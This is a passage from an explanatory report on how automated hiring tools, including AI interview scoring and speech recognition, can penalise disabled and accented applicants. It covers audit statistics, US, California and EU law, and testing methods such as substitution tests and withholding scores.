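In the worked example, an employer could catch the problem by comparing the pass rates of applicants with and without the condition, but it would need to know who has it. Of 1,000 applicants, 20 have the condition, and about two of them pass instead of six. If the employer knew about all 20, this result would be fairly strong evidence of a problem, because a fair test would pass two or fewer of them only about 4% of the time.

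Many applicants don't tell employers about a disability. If one in four does, the employer knows of five applicants with the condition. Even if all five fail, a fair test would produce that result 17% of the time, so the employer could easily attribute it to chance.

Comparing all disabled applicants with everyone else requires far more data. An auditor would need roughly 1,000 disabled applicants and 9,000 others to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between selection rates of 26% and 30%. Even then, the ratio of the two rates would be about 87%, which meets the four-fifths rule.

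Large vendors have enough applicants to do this and could look at narrower groups. But a group such as "speech impairment" would still combine people who stutter with those who have dysarthria or a deaf accent. Their scores could fall for different reasons and by different amounts, and some might not fall at all. Dividing the group further makes each subgroup more uniform but also smaller.

Studies of job performance can also only include people who were hired. If 2% of the 1,124 people in the five organisations Liff and colleagues studied had the speech condition, that would be about 22 people. But if everyone had first passed the cut-off in the example, the share would fall to 0.6%, or about seven people.

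### Applicants without a score

Some of the people with the most serious difficulties never appear in the data. Leutner and colleagues describe HireVue's safeguard for interviews where speech recognition has extremely low confidence in the transcript. Instead of scoring the interview, the system shows an "Insufficient Data Error" and flags the recording for a person to review. Possible causes include background noise, a quiet microphone, too few words and an unintelligible voice.

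Sending a transcript full of errors to a reviewer is much better than scoring it, and might protect someone with severe dysarthria. The benefit depends on what the reviewer does next and on how bad a transcript must be to trigger a review. An applicant whose transcript is only moderately bad would still get a score.

The safeguard also makes the software look more accurate, because a study of the scores will leave out people whose answers the software couldn't process and mostly describe those whose answers it processed well. Similarly, for one of their models, Singhania and colleagues discarded any video in which the software found a face in less than 70% of the frames. A blind applicant who sat partly out of view could be left out of the study under this rule.

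Accommodations have the same effect. If an employer gives a deaf applicant a written interview, the applicant has no automated score to compare with anyone else's. Other applicants give up when they see the video format. Most people invited to the AI interview in *Better Together* also gave up, whatever their reasons. An auditor could count unfinished and unscored interviews as a separate outcome, but would still need to know which of those applicants were disabled.

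### New York City's audit law

New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and notify applicants.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each group. This is the share of the group's applicants that the tool selected, divided by the share for the group it selected most often. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

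The required comparison doesn't cover disability, age, accent or first language, though auditors may examine them voluntarily. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by auditors who have worked under the law, points out that the comparison by race and sex is the only analysis the law explicitly requires. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes the same coverage.

Adding disability to the list would not be enough, because other parts of the rules would weaken the test. An auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios, though the published summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. Many individual disabilities would fall below 2%. The auditor also excludes people whose group is unknown, which for disability could be most applicants, and reports only how many there were.

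Very small groups produce unstable impact ratios even when the auditor includes them. One of the city's examples, for a tool that scores "culture fit", has four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of them scored above the median, for an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

When a tool gives scores instead of pass or fail decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can miss differences elsewhere in the score range. In the worked example, about 20% of people with the speech condition would score above the median, compared with 50% of others, a ratio of 0.41. This understates the problem if an employer takes only the top 30%, because the ratio at that cutoff is 0.29.

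The rules' definition of a tool's output also excludes the output of software that only transcribes interviews. An auditor has to test the scores from a system like HireVue's, but doesn't have to check whether the transcripts are worse for some speakers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process.

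Even the existing categories may need revision. The city defines them by reference to the EEO-1, a form on which larger American employers must report their workers' sex and race each year. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending that requirement, as Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*.

### Are group statistics the right test for disability?

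A defender of Local Law 144 could reply that leaving out disability was reasonable. Comparing pass rates works fairly well for sex and race, because there are only a few groups, most are large, and many applicants are willing to say which they belong to. Disabled people have little in common as a group, and there is no reason to expect the same interview software to affect both a wheelchair user and a person who stutters. On this view, a test should be judged by whether it measures a particular person's ability, which a group's pass rate doesn't show.

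This reply is right that a single ratio for all disabled people is a weak test, but that is a good reason to use a different test rather than none. An employer who publishes a clean audit under Local Law 144 may also lead applicants and managers to think that somebody has checked the tool for disability bias.

Group statistics have limits for race too. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains that the impact ratio is practical because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who was qualified, but that equal ratios don't guarantee fairness. The dilution in the worked example can also hide a penalty for accent. If software marks down a fifth of Asian applicants because it can't transcribe their accents, and treats the others fairly, the ratio for Asian applicants can't fall below 0.80.

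An alternative to comparing pass rates is to change a single detail and see whether the decision changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026) gives AI agents matched profiles that differ only in the person's name. If the decision changes, the name caused it, whatever the overall pass rates are. Matched pairs are much harder to make for disability, because it can affect the wording, timing and sound of a whole answer.

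Another option is to assess the same person twice, once in the usual format and once in a format that the disability doesn't affect. A single pair of interviews would show little, because people's scores vary from one occasion to the next. With HireVue's retest correlation of 0.72, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.75, in units of the score's own standard deviation. The penalty in the worked example is 0.83, so an applicant might lose that much just by having a bad day. Being reasonably sure about one person would take about four pairs of interviews, which is too many to ask of a job applicant.

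A vendor could pay volunteers to do it instead. People without the condition would also need to take both versions, in case one format is harder for everyone. About 15 people in each group would give the vendor at least an 80% chance of detecting the penalty in the example, though it would probably need more people if the condition affects people differently. This test needs far fewer people than the 10,000 applicants needed to compare pass rates, because it compares two scores from the same person. The vendor would also know which volunteers had the condition, because it would have recruited them for it.

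## When are fluency and enthusiasm part of the job, and what does the law require?

Some jobs depend on how a person speaks. A customer with a tax problem needs an adviser they can follow, and an anxious patient may do better with a nurse who sounds kind. An employer could therefore accept that slurred speech lowers a communication score but argue that the lower score is accurate. If the job requires clear speech, the lower score isn't construct-irrelevant variance.

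US courts have accepted a version of this argument. Manuel Fragante, who had moved to Hawaii from the Philippines, got the highest score of more than 700 people on a written test for a clerk's job at Honolulu's vehicle licensing office. The city turned him down after interviewers found his accent hard to understand. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled for the city because the clerk had to answer questions from the public at a counter and by phone.

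The argument succeeds only if the score measures what the job needs. Scores for communication and enthusiasm often measure something slightly different.

### Being understood and sounding standard

A listener can notice a strong accent and still understand every word. In a 1995 experiment, the linguists Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing played recordings of Mandarin speakers talking in English to listeners who were native English speakers. The listeners wrote down what they heard and separately rated the strength of each accent. They often transcribed every word correctly in recordings they rated as heavily accented.

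A call centre needs agents whom callers can understand, and it can measure this fairly directly by counting how often callers ask an agent to repeat something. Suppose callers ask an agent with a strong accent to repeat two things per call, and each repetition takes eight seconds. This adds about 4% to a six-minute call. The employer can decide whether 4% matters, but it couldn't decide that from a communication score of 2.6 out of 5.

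Concern about customers doesn't seem to explain most of the bias against accents, since Maindidze and colleagues found that the bias was not significantly smaller for jobs that involve less speaking. An automated score can also be low even when customers are happy with the speaker, as D.K. reported.

The employer's defence is more convincing when a speech impairment is severe. Many callers would struggle to understand a person with severe dysarthria, at least at first, so a low score for a telephone job might be right. The employer would still have to consider whether the person could do the job in another way.

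### A vet, a newsreader and an English test

Automated speaking tests are a harder case, because spoken English is what they are meant to measure. In 2017 Louise Kennedy, an Irish veterinarian with two degrees, took the Pearson Test of English for an Australian visa. She scored 74 out of 90 for speaking and needed 79, according to The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers* (2017). Many news reports described this as a native speaker failing an English test.

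That account is only roughly right. Kennedy didn't have to take the test, because Australia accepts that Irish citizens speak competent English, but this gave her no points towards the visa. SBS's *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application* reports that she had 45 points and needed 60. Her "proficient" result earned 10 points, which left her five short. A "superior" result would have earned 20. She applied for a partner visa instead, which cost A$3,330 more.

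Pearson replied that 74 was well within the range for a native speaker. According to SBS, its head of English for Asia Pacific also said that "nobody has perfect mastery of the English language". This is a fair point, because the test includes reading aloud, describing an image and summarising a lecture, and native speakers can do poorly at tasks like summarising.

Chance could also explain a five-point shortfall. If a person's scores vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 4 points, someone who averages 80 would score 74 or less about 7% of the time. Pearson offered Kennedy a free second attempt, but she worried that her current visa would run out first.

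A second case looks more like a problem with accent. A Singapore-born nursing student in Melbourne had once read radio news in English. She scored 90 for both listening and writing but only 62 for speaking, eight points below what the nursing regulator required. Such a large gap is suspicious, but nobody has published a comparison of her speaking score with human ratings of the recording, so the cause is unknown.

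Pearson trained its automated scoring system on nearly 400,000 spoken responses that people had rated, so the software could have learned any bias those people had against non-standard accents. Pearson nevertheless told The New Daily that automated scoring is impartial because a speaker's appearance and personality don't affect software.

These tests can also score a disability as poor English. A person who stutters in every language they speak may know English perfectly but will lose marks on a test that counts hesitations against fluency. An immigration department might learn more about whether a vet can work in English from two years of work with Australian horse owners, which Kennedy had already done.

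### Results and manner

An employer can also confuse the result a worker must achieve with the usual way of achieving it. The appendix to the EEOC's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act* gives the example of a sack handler with a back impairment. The job seems to require lifting fifty-pound sacks and carrying them from a loading dock to a storage room. But the employer decides that the essential function is to get the sacks to the storage room, which the worker might be able to do without carrying them.

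A call-centre agent's essential function might similarly be to solve customers' problems. Speaking smoothly is one way to do that, but an agent who stutters could solve as many problems, or could solve them by chat if the employer offers it.

The EEOC also limits this reasoning. If a security guard's job includes inspecting identity cards, an employer doesn't have to give a blind guard an assistant to look at them, because the assistant would be doing the guard's job. By the same logic, an employer probably wouldn't have to pay someone to talk to callers for an agent.

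Employers can also set demanding standards for results. Under the EEOC's guidance, a hotel that requires staff to clean 16 rooms a day doesn't have to explain why it didn't choose 10, as long as it enforces the requirement in practice. A call centre could therefore require agents to solve ten calls an hour. If a stutter makes each call 20% longer, an agent who would otherwise solve ten will solve only about eight. The employer might lawfully reject them for that if no accommodation would help, but it should measure solved calls rather than infer them from fluency in an interview.

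Warmth is harder to separate from results, because reassuring a customer can itself be a result. Pan American World Airways made this argument in 1971, when it defended hiring only women as flight attendants with evidence that women were better at reassuring anxious passengers. A federal appeals court accepted that this might be true but ruled against Pan Am, because the airline's essential business was to transport passengers safely.

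That case was about sex discrimination, and the rules for disability are different. It still shows why customer ratings may not be enough to decide whether an agent's manner is part of the job. If customers find a monotone voice cold, an agent with Parkinson's disease could get low satisfaction ratings even after solving every problem. Those ratings would be real evidence that manner affects satisfaction, but they would partly reflect customers mistaking a symptom for coldness.

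In a few jobs, employers pay mostly for manner. A voice actor who can't vary their pitch, for example, can't play most parts. But vendors sell scores for enthusiasm and confidence to employers filling many other jobs, including ones where workers rarely meet a customer.

### The Americans with Disabilities Act

American disability law draws much the same distinctions. Four of its rules matter most for automated assessments:

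| Rule | What employers must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection criteria | Avoid criteria that screen out disabled people because of disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity | Justify a minimum confidence score for the particular job |
| Tests | Make sure results reflect the skill they are testing, not an impaired sensory, manual or speaking skill | Let an applicant with dysarthria answer tax questions in writing |
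| Medical inquiries | Wait until after a job offer to require a medical examination or ask about disability | Avoid a pre-offer test that reveals a psychiatric condition |
| Accommodation | Make reasonable changes for a known disability, unless they would cause undue hardship | Provide a human captioner for a deaf applicant |

The rule on selection criteria covers any that screen people out "even unintentionally", according to the EEOC's guidance, which the accessibility website Corada reproduces in *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*. The rule is meant to make criteria fit an applicant's actual ability to do the job. The employer therefore has to justify a criterion for the position it is filling, and a vendor's general claim that confidence matters at work is not enough.

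According to the EEOC's manual for employers, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Technical assistance manual on the employment provisions (Title I)* (2026), even when a criterion is job-related, the employer must also consider whether a reasonable accommodation would let the person meet it.

The rule on tests comes closest to the idea of construct-irrelevant variance. Its text, quoted in ILRU's *Employment*, requires results to reflect whatever a test "purports to measure" rather than an applicant's impaired speaking skills, unless speaking is the skill the employer is testing. Congress put the rule in the Act itself, so the EEOC can't remove it by changing a regulation.

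An employer could try to use that exception by calling its interview a test of spoken communication. Even then, according to Corada's copy of the guidance, it couldn't exclude a disabled person for a poor result unless the skill was necessary for an essential function of the job and no reasonable accommodation would let the person perform that function. The same condition applies to speed, so an employer that rejected a disabled applicant because of Emotify's three-second limit would need to show that the job requires such quick recognition.

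The rule on tests covers only impairments of sensory, manual or speaking skills. It clearly covers someone who stutters, but it may not cover an autistic applicant who avoids eye contact and has no difficulty speaking. That applicant would then have to rely on the broader rule about selection criteria.

### When does a test become a medical inquiry?

The ban on medical examinations before a job offer is meant to stop employers from learning about a disability and rejecting the applicant because of it. Employers may still ask applicants whether they can do the job and how they would do it.

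Some personality tests fall under the ban. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that Rent-A-Center had broken the law by using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory to choose people for promotion. The test was designed partly to detect mental illness, and the court treated it as a medical examination, even though the company said it wanted to measure personality traits, not diagnose anyone.

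This precedent only partly helps the complaints against Aon and Criteria. Both companies designed their tests for employers, so the complainants would have to rely more on the resemblance to an autism questionnaire. An automated interview seems even less likely to count as a medical examination if it produces only a communication score. It might count as one if the vendor inferred a condition such as depression from an applicant's voice.

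### Asking for an accommodation

An employer generally has to accommodate only a disability it knows about, so the applicant usually has to ask, ideally before the test. The EEOC's guidance makes an exception for people who discover a problem only when they begin. In its example, a person with a visual impairment finds that the print has too little contrast and can ask for a different version at that point.

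Automated interviews fit this system poorly because applicants can't see that software is measuring their pauses, whereas they would notice print that is too faint. They may not learn that they needed an accommodation until the employer rejects them, if they learn it at all.

Getting an accommodation approved isn't always enough either. In *Screened Out Onscreen*, Moss (2023) imagines an applicant with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who should get ten extra seconds to respond but doesn't because of a software glitch. The EEOC said in 2022 that employers would probably be liable for this sort of vendor failure. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, notes that this could apply even if the applicant told only the vendor and the employer never found out.

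Accommodation also does little for the many applicants who don't disclose a disability. The rule on selection criteria can protect them, but usually only after the employer has rejected them.

### Can one rejected applicant win a case?

An applicant doesn't need statistics about disabled people as a group, because the EEOC's regulation covers criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities". The four-fifths rule and the need for thousands of applicants therefore matter much less in disability law than in cases about race or sex.

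The applicant still has to show that the disability caused the rejection. Suppose software gives a deaf applicant 2 out of 5 for communication, based on an automatic transcript full of errors. A person then transcribes the same recording correctly, and the software gives the new transcript a 4. If the employer's cut-off was 3, the change in score would be strong evidence that the software screened out the applicant because of their deaf accent, even without data on other deaf applicants.

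Under the law, the case is easier to prove in principle than to prepare, because most applicants couldn't carry out this comparison. The employer or vendor has the recording, the transcript and the scoring software, and applicants would probably need a lawsuit or a government investigation to get them.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

**Disparate impact** is the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended it to be. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted guidance on AI in hiring, but its 2022 document *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* is still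 available in an archived copy.

The order's wording covers disparate impact claims under any federal statute, including disability law, so the EEOC has little reason to pursue an employer whose software unintentionally screens out people who stutter. But the Americans with Disabilities Act still bans criteria that have this effect, and a president can't repeal that ban by order. The Supreme Court also recognised disparate impact claims under the Act in 2003.

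Other disability claims don't depend on disparate impact. An employer that refuses to provide a captioner has broken the accommodation rule, regardless of how its interview affects deaf people in general. Claims about medical inquiries don't depend on disparate impact either, and claims under the rule on tests probably don't, since that rule concerns whether a particular person's result reflects their ability. A government lawyer opposed to disparate impact might disagree about the rule on tests.

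The EEOC plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, but this should make little difference to disability cases because those guidelines never covered disability.

Applicants can still sue once they have filed a charge with the EEOC and the agency has closed it. In practice, though, few people rejected for an entry-level job can afford a lawyer and an expert to examine scoring software. The EEOC could have done this for them but is now unlikely to.

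### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private lawsuit about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in California in 2023. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening tools rejected applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday sells the software and didn't make the final hiring decisions, so the court first had to decide whether the law applied to it. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be its customers' agent, because it was plausible that they had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

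The 2026 rulings on disability concern a second plaintiff, Jill Hughes. In March, Judge Rita Lin dismissed her disability claim but gave the plaintiffs until March 27 to correct their complaint, HR Dive reported. The new complaint alleged that hiring algorithms can detect indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them.

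On June 22, Lin allowed this claim to continue. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday had argued that the court hadn't given Hughes permission to add a new theory about proxies, but Lin decided that it had. The ruling was about what the plaintiffs could put in their complaint. Lin did not find that Workday's software detects illness or discriminates against anyone.

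The case also concerns job applications rather than speech. A gap in a work history can suggest medical treatment in a way that a stutter or a still face does not, so even a victory for Hughes wouldn't settle whether an interview score is lawful. But it could make other claims easier by establishing that a vendor is liable when its software uses a proxy for disability.

Lin's June ruling may matter more for its treatment of California law. The plaintiffs claim that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin held that this was enough for even applicants outside the state to bring claims under California law. Workday can also be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. Many other technology companies are based in California, so applicants in states with weaker laws might use the same argument against them.

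The age claims have gone further. In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the case, and in July 2026 Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on those claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California has gone further than the federal government in regulating this technology. Its regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act took effect on October 1, 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) covers software that analyzes facial expression, word choice or voice in online interviews. The rules apply even if the software only helps a person decide, so an employer can't avoid them by having a recruiter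 look at the score.

The section on interviews in California's employment discrimination regulations says that a system that analyzes "tone of voice, facial expressions or other physical characteristics or behavior" may discriminate because of disability, race, national origin or gender, and that an employer may need to provide an accommodation. Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) describes the prohibition as applying to a system that discriminates during an interview, so analyzing tone or expression is not itself banned.

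Several other provisions are likely to have more effect:

- **Accent:** an employer may not discriminate because of an accent unless it proves that the accent "interferes materially" with the person's ability to do the job. The new rules extend this to automated systems. An employer would need evidence like the number of times callers ask an agent to repeat something, and a low pronunciation score would probably not be enough.
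- **Tests:** results must reflect an applicant's skills and not their disability, unless the affected skill is what the employer is testing. Unlike the federal rule, this covers every disability, including autism and facial paralysis.
- **Statistics:** an applicant doesn't need to compare disabled and non-disabled people to show that a criterion screened them out.
- **Alternatives:** even a job-related criterion is unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well.
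- **Medical inquiries:** these can include a question, puzzle or game that is "likely to elicit information about a disability". The ACLU may find this easier to prove about Emotify than that Criteria designed it to detect autism.

The rules define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one, which resembles the statistical accounts that Hellman describes. Slow speech fits this definition badly, since most slow speakers have no disability. That may not matter much, because the ban also covers any other selection criterion that discriminates against a disabled applicant.

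Employers don't have to test their software for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, how good the tests were and what they did about the results. An employer that audited only for race and sex bias would have little relevant testing to show in a case about stuttering. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) also notes that employers must keep data from automated systems for at least four years. A rejected applicant with a lawyer could use those records to find out what the software transcribed and how it scored the answer.

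### The European Union's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers, schools and universities from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. European Commission guidelines from the same month apply the ban to job applicants as well as staff. Lawmakers gave the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition as one reason for the ban.

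The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Act lists excitement and satisfaction as examples of emotions, so a system that scores an applicant's enthusiasm from their tone is probably illegal. Confidence is less clear, because a vendor could describe it as a lasting trait rather than an emotion. Software can legally detect that someone is smiling or whispering, as long as it doesn't use this to infer an emotion.

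The ban does not cover an enthusiasm score based only on a transcript, because text is not biometric data. It also does not cover a communication score that drops because speech recognition fails on a deaf accent. The ban would therefore protect an applicant with Parkinson's disease from some scores based on a misreading of their face or voice, but it would do almost nothing for someone in D.K.'s position.

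Other parts of the Act address those systems. It classes AI that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, along with AI that decides university admissions or marks students' work. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias, allow for human oversight and meet EU accessibility requirements. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Until then, a disabled applicant whose answers the software can't transcribe will have to rely mainly on older laws, including a directive from 2000 that requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation.

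## What would measure the ability and not the disability?

An employer who wants to know whether applicants can explain a tax rule could ask them to explain one and judge the explanation, instead of inferring the skill from pitch, pauses or eye contact. Changing the task this way comes closest to measuring the ability itself. Employers and vendors can also keep the interview and remove some signals from the score, test what remains, or have a person check the result, but these options do less to stop disability and accent from affecting the score.

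### Work samples and written answers

A **work sample** is a test in which applicants do part of the job. Applicants to a call centre might answer three customers' questions by chat and get marks for whether each reply solves the problem. A stutter or a still face can't lower the score, because neither appears in the reply.

Amazon has tried a test that falls between a work sample and an interview, which Liu, McNeney and colleagues describe in *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*. 3,174 recently hired staff worked through five linked scenarios about dealing with colleagues and recorded a spoken response to each. Forty psychologists rated the recordings for interpersonal and decision-making skills. Software then transcribed the responses, and a language model learned to predict the psychologists' ratings from the transcripts.

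A realistic task doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of job performance. The model's scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.74 with the average human ratings, but at only 0.12 with managers' ratings of overall job performance. Liu and colleagues estimate that the second correlation would be 0.23 if managers' ratings were perfectly reliable and the staff varied as much as applicants, who haven't yet passed a selection process.

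It doesn't remove the other faults either. The word error rate was 11% for American accents, 18% for Indian accents and 21% for Chinese accents. The psychologists were trained to avoid bias but, like HireVue's raters, they could hear an accent or a stutter. The researchers compared scores by sex and race but not by disability.

Written answers avoid speech recognition. In *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students* (2016), Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues looked at essays by people with and without learning disabilities or ADHD. On average, the software and human raters gave similar scores in every group. This is encouraging, though both could be too harsh on spelling mistakes.

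Writing is harder than speaking for many people with dyslexia, and typing is slow for someone with poor hand control. Liu and colleagues cite research in which spoken answers produced smaller differences between demographic groups than written ones. In their own pilot, speaking took 13% less time. An employer also can't be sure that an applicant at home wrote the answer without a chatbot. Supervising the task would help, but it would take staff time.

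Letting applicants choose between speaking and writing is therefore probably better than making everyone write. The employer would need to check that the two formats give comparable scores. If the same person typically scores 0.3 points higher in writing, for instance, a single cut-off would favour those who chose to write. The employer could correct for this using scores from volunteers who complete both versions.

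### Dropping pitch, gaze and response time

If an employer keeps the interview, the vendor can still remove the features that disability changes most. Removing only the group labels does little, as Booth and colleagues found with mock interviews by 511 students. Their model didn't receive the students' gender, but it did receive pitch and other features that partly reveal it. For all seven traits they studied, the gap between men and women was larger in the model's scores than in the human ratings, relative to the spread of each. The model's scores were also less spread out than the ratings, which may partly explain this.

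In a companion paper, *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2021), the same team tried removing features that carried a lot of information about gender. A reduced set of features from words, voice and face gave the best balance of accuracy, bias and fairness, and words alone did almost as well. According to a summary in *FairSSL* (2025), combining several types of data improved the predictions only slightly and made them less fair.

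A small loss of accuracy matters little to most employers. Suppose dropping voice and face from a score lowers its correlation with job performance from 0.24 to 0.22. If the employer hires the top 30% of applicants, the average performance of its hires falls by about 0.02 standard deviations.

These results concern gender, and a vendor can't assume they hold for disability. To find out which features reveal a stutter, it would need recordings of people who stutter. Even then, biased ratings could affect the score through the transcript, as in the earlier example of repeated words.

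Accommodating applicants who take longer to respond requires changing the interview as well as the model. Even if delays don't affect the score, a voice agent can still cut someone off after four seconds of silence. Letting applicants press a button when they finish speaking would solve this for most people and cost very little.

### Testing the same answer twice

A vendor can find out how much delivery affects a score by keeping the answer the same and changing only how it reaches the model. For a system that scores transcripts, the simplest version of this **substitution test** compares a human transcript with the software's own:

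1. Recruit, say, 30 deaf speakers and 30 hearing speakers, and ask everyone the same interview questions.
2. Have a person transcribe each recording word for word, and ask the speaker to correct any mistakes.
3. Run the scoring model on both the human transcript and the automatic one, with identical settings.
4. For each speaker, subtract the score for the human transcript from the score for the automatic one.
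5. Compare the average change in the two groups.

The results might look like this, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Human transcript | Automatic transcript | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf speakers | 3.4 | 2.7 | −0.7 |
| Hearing speakers | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |

Speech recognition lowers everyone's scores here, but it lowers deaf speakers' scores by 0.6 points more. The 0.1-point difference between the groups' scores on human transcripts is not evidence of bias, because the answers came from different people and vary in quality.

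The vendor should decide before the test how large an extra loss it will accept, such as 0.2 points. The system passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the extra loss lies below that limit. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.86, which is entirely above 0.2, so the system fails.

That condition prevents a vendor from passing by testing very few people. With five speakers in each group, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.3. The vendor could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference, but the test would be inconclusive and the vendor would need to test more speakers.

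A third transcript, with repetitions and fillers removed, would show how much of a low score comes from recognition errors and how much from disfluencies. If scores rise from the automatic transcript to the verbatim human one, the gain comes from correcting recognition errors, and any further gain with the cleaned transcript comes from removing disfluencies. A large company could afford this. Sixty people each giving five two-minute answers would produce 600 minutes of audio, and Liu and colleagues had professionals transcribe twice that amount to measure error rates at Amazon.

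Testing a system that scores voice or facial expression is harder, because the words have to stay the same while the delivery changes. An engineer could slow down a recording, lengthen its pauses or flatten its pitch, then score it again. This keeps everything else constant, but slowed speech doesn't sound much like dysarthria. Alternatively, people with and without dysarthria could read the same answers aloud. Their speech would be real, but reading would hide other effects of the condition, such as giving shorter answers because speaking is tiring.

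*Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (2020) compared people who had to wear masks for an English speaking test during the pandemic with similar people who took it before the mask rule. The masks changed the sound of the recordings, and the wearers also spoke slightly differently, but neither human nor automated scores differed between the groups. So some changes in sound need not affect a system's scores, though a mask distorts speech far less than severe dysarthria does.

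Loukina and Buzick (2017), in *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments for Test Takers*, studied people with speech or hearing impairments. The software made more transcription errors for these speakers than for others, yet tended to give them higher scores than human raters did. The study was small, and it can't show whether the raters were too harsh or the software too generous. Still, the result is a good reason to count large unexplained gains as failures too, since a vendor that looks only for losses would miss errors that raise scores.

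### Finding the question that causes the gap

Sometimes the problem is a single question. **Differential item functioning** means that people from different groups who are equal on a trait tend to score differently on one question. To look for it, a researcher matches people from two groups by their scores on the other questions, then compares their scores on the suspect question.

Suppose an interview has ten questions, and a researcher compares autistic and non-autistic applicants who each average 3.5 on nine of them. The autistic applicants average 2.5 on the tenth, "Tell me a little bit about yourself", and the others average 3.4. That question probably measures something besides communication skill, such as the ability to guess what an interviewer wants to hear. The employer could replace it with a specific question about qualifications or experience, as Maras and colleagues did.

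This method can't detect a penalty that applies equally to every question. If a stutter lowers each score by half a point, a person who stutters and deserves a 4 gets 3.5 throughout. The researcher will match them with someone who deserves a 3.5, and the two will get the same score on the tenth question. The test looks fair even though it underrates everyone who stutters. Booth and colleagues suggest the method for checking human ratings, where it has the same weakness. A substitution test can detect such a penalty because it compares each person with themselves.

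### Withholding a score

A system can also decline to score an answer that contains too little evidence. In *When AI Should Not Decide* (November 2026), Alsayed tested several rules for doing this. A language model wrote 540 interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. Some showed the required skill, some described bad practice, and some left out the information needed to judge. Each answer came in three styles that were meant to have the same content.

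Alsayed compared four approaches. In the simplest, a model scored each answer on three criteria, and the system made a decision only if the average was high or low enough. In the second, the model classified the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. The third also required a quotation for each judgment and checked that the quoted words appeared in the answer. One verified piece of negative evidence led to a rejection, positive evidence on all three criteria led to an advance, and anything else meant no decision. The fourth added a stability rule, which required the same decision for all three styles of an answer if an AI annotator had judged them equivalent.

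These were the results for the final 216 answers:

| Approach | Decisions made | Decisions withheld | Disagreements with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 154 | 62 | 3 (1.9%) |
| Evidence classified | 200 | 16 | 9 (4.5%) |
| Quotations checked | 195 | 21 | 8 (4.1%) |
| Stability rule added | 184 | 32 | 7 (3.8%) |

Of the 11 extra decisions the stability rule withheld, ten had agreed with the reference judgment. The rule did better in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 extra decisions it withheld had disagreed with the reference. The simplest approach had the fewest disagreements but withheld almost twice as many decisions as any other, so none of the four approaches was clearly best.

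The reference judgments came mostly from the same family of AI models that wrote the answers, so even a perfect result would show only that the AI was consistent. Alsayed included no real applicants and didn't test fairness between groups.

The most useful idea for disabled applicants is the distinction between missing evidence and negative evidence. A transcript that reads "boat returns phone the form" doesn't show that the applicant communicates badly. Under these rules it should lead to no decision, but many scoring models would give it a low score.

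But checking quotations wouldn't protect an applicant from words that speech recognition invented. If the software transcribes a pause as "I left because of an argument with my manager," a scoring model can quote that sentence as negative evidence, and the quotation will pass the check because it appears in the transcript. The stability rule is also hard to apply outside an experiment. A real applicant gives each answer only once, so software would have to write the other versions.

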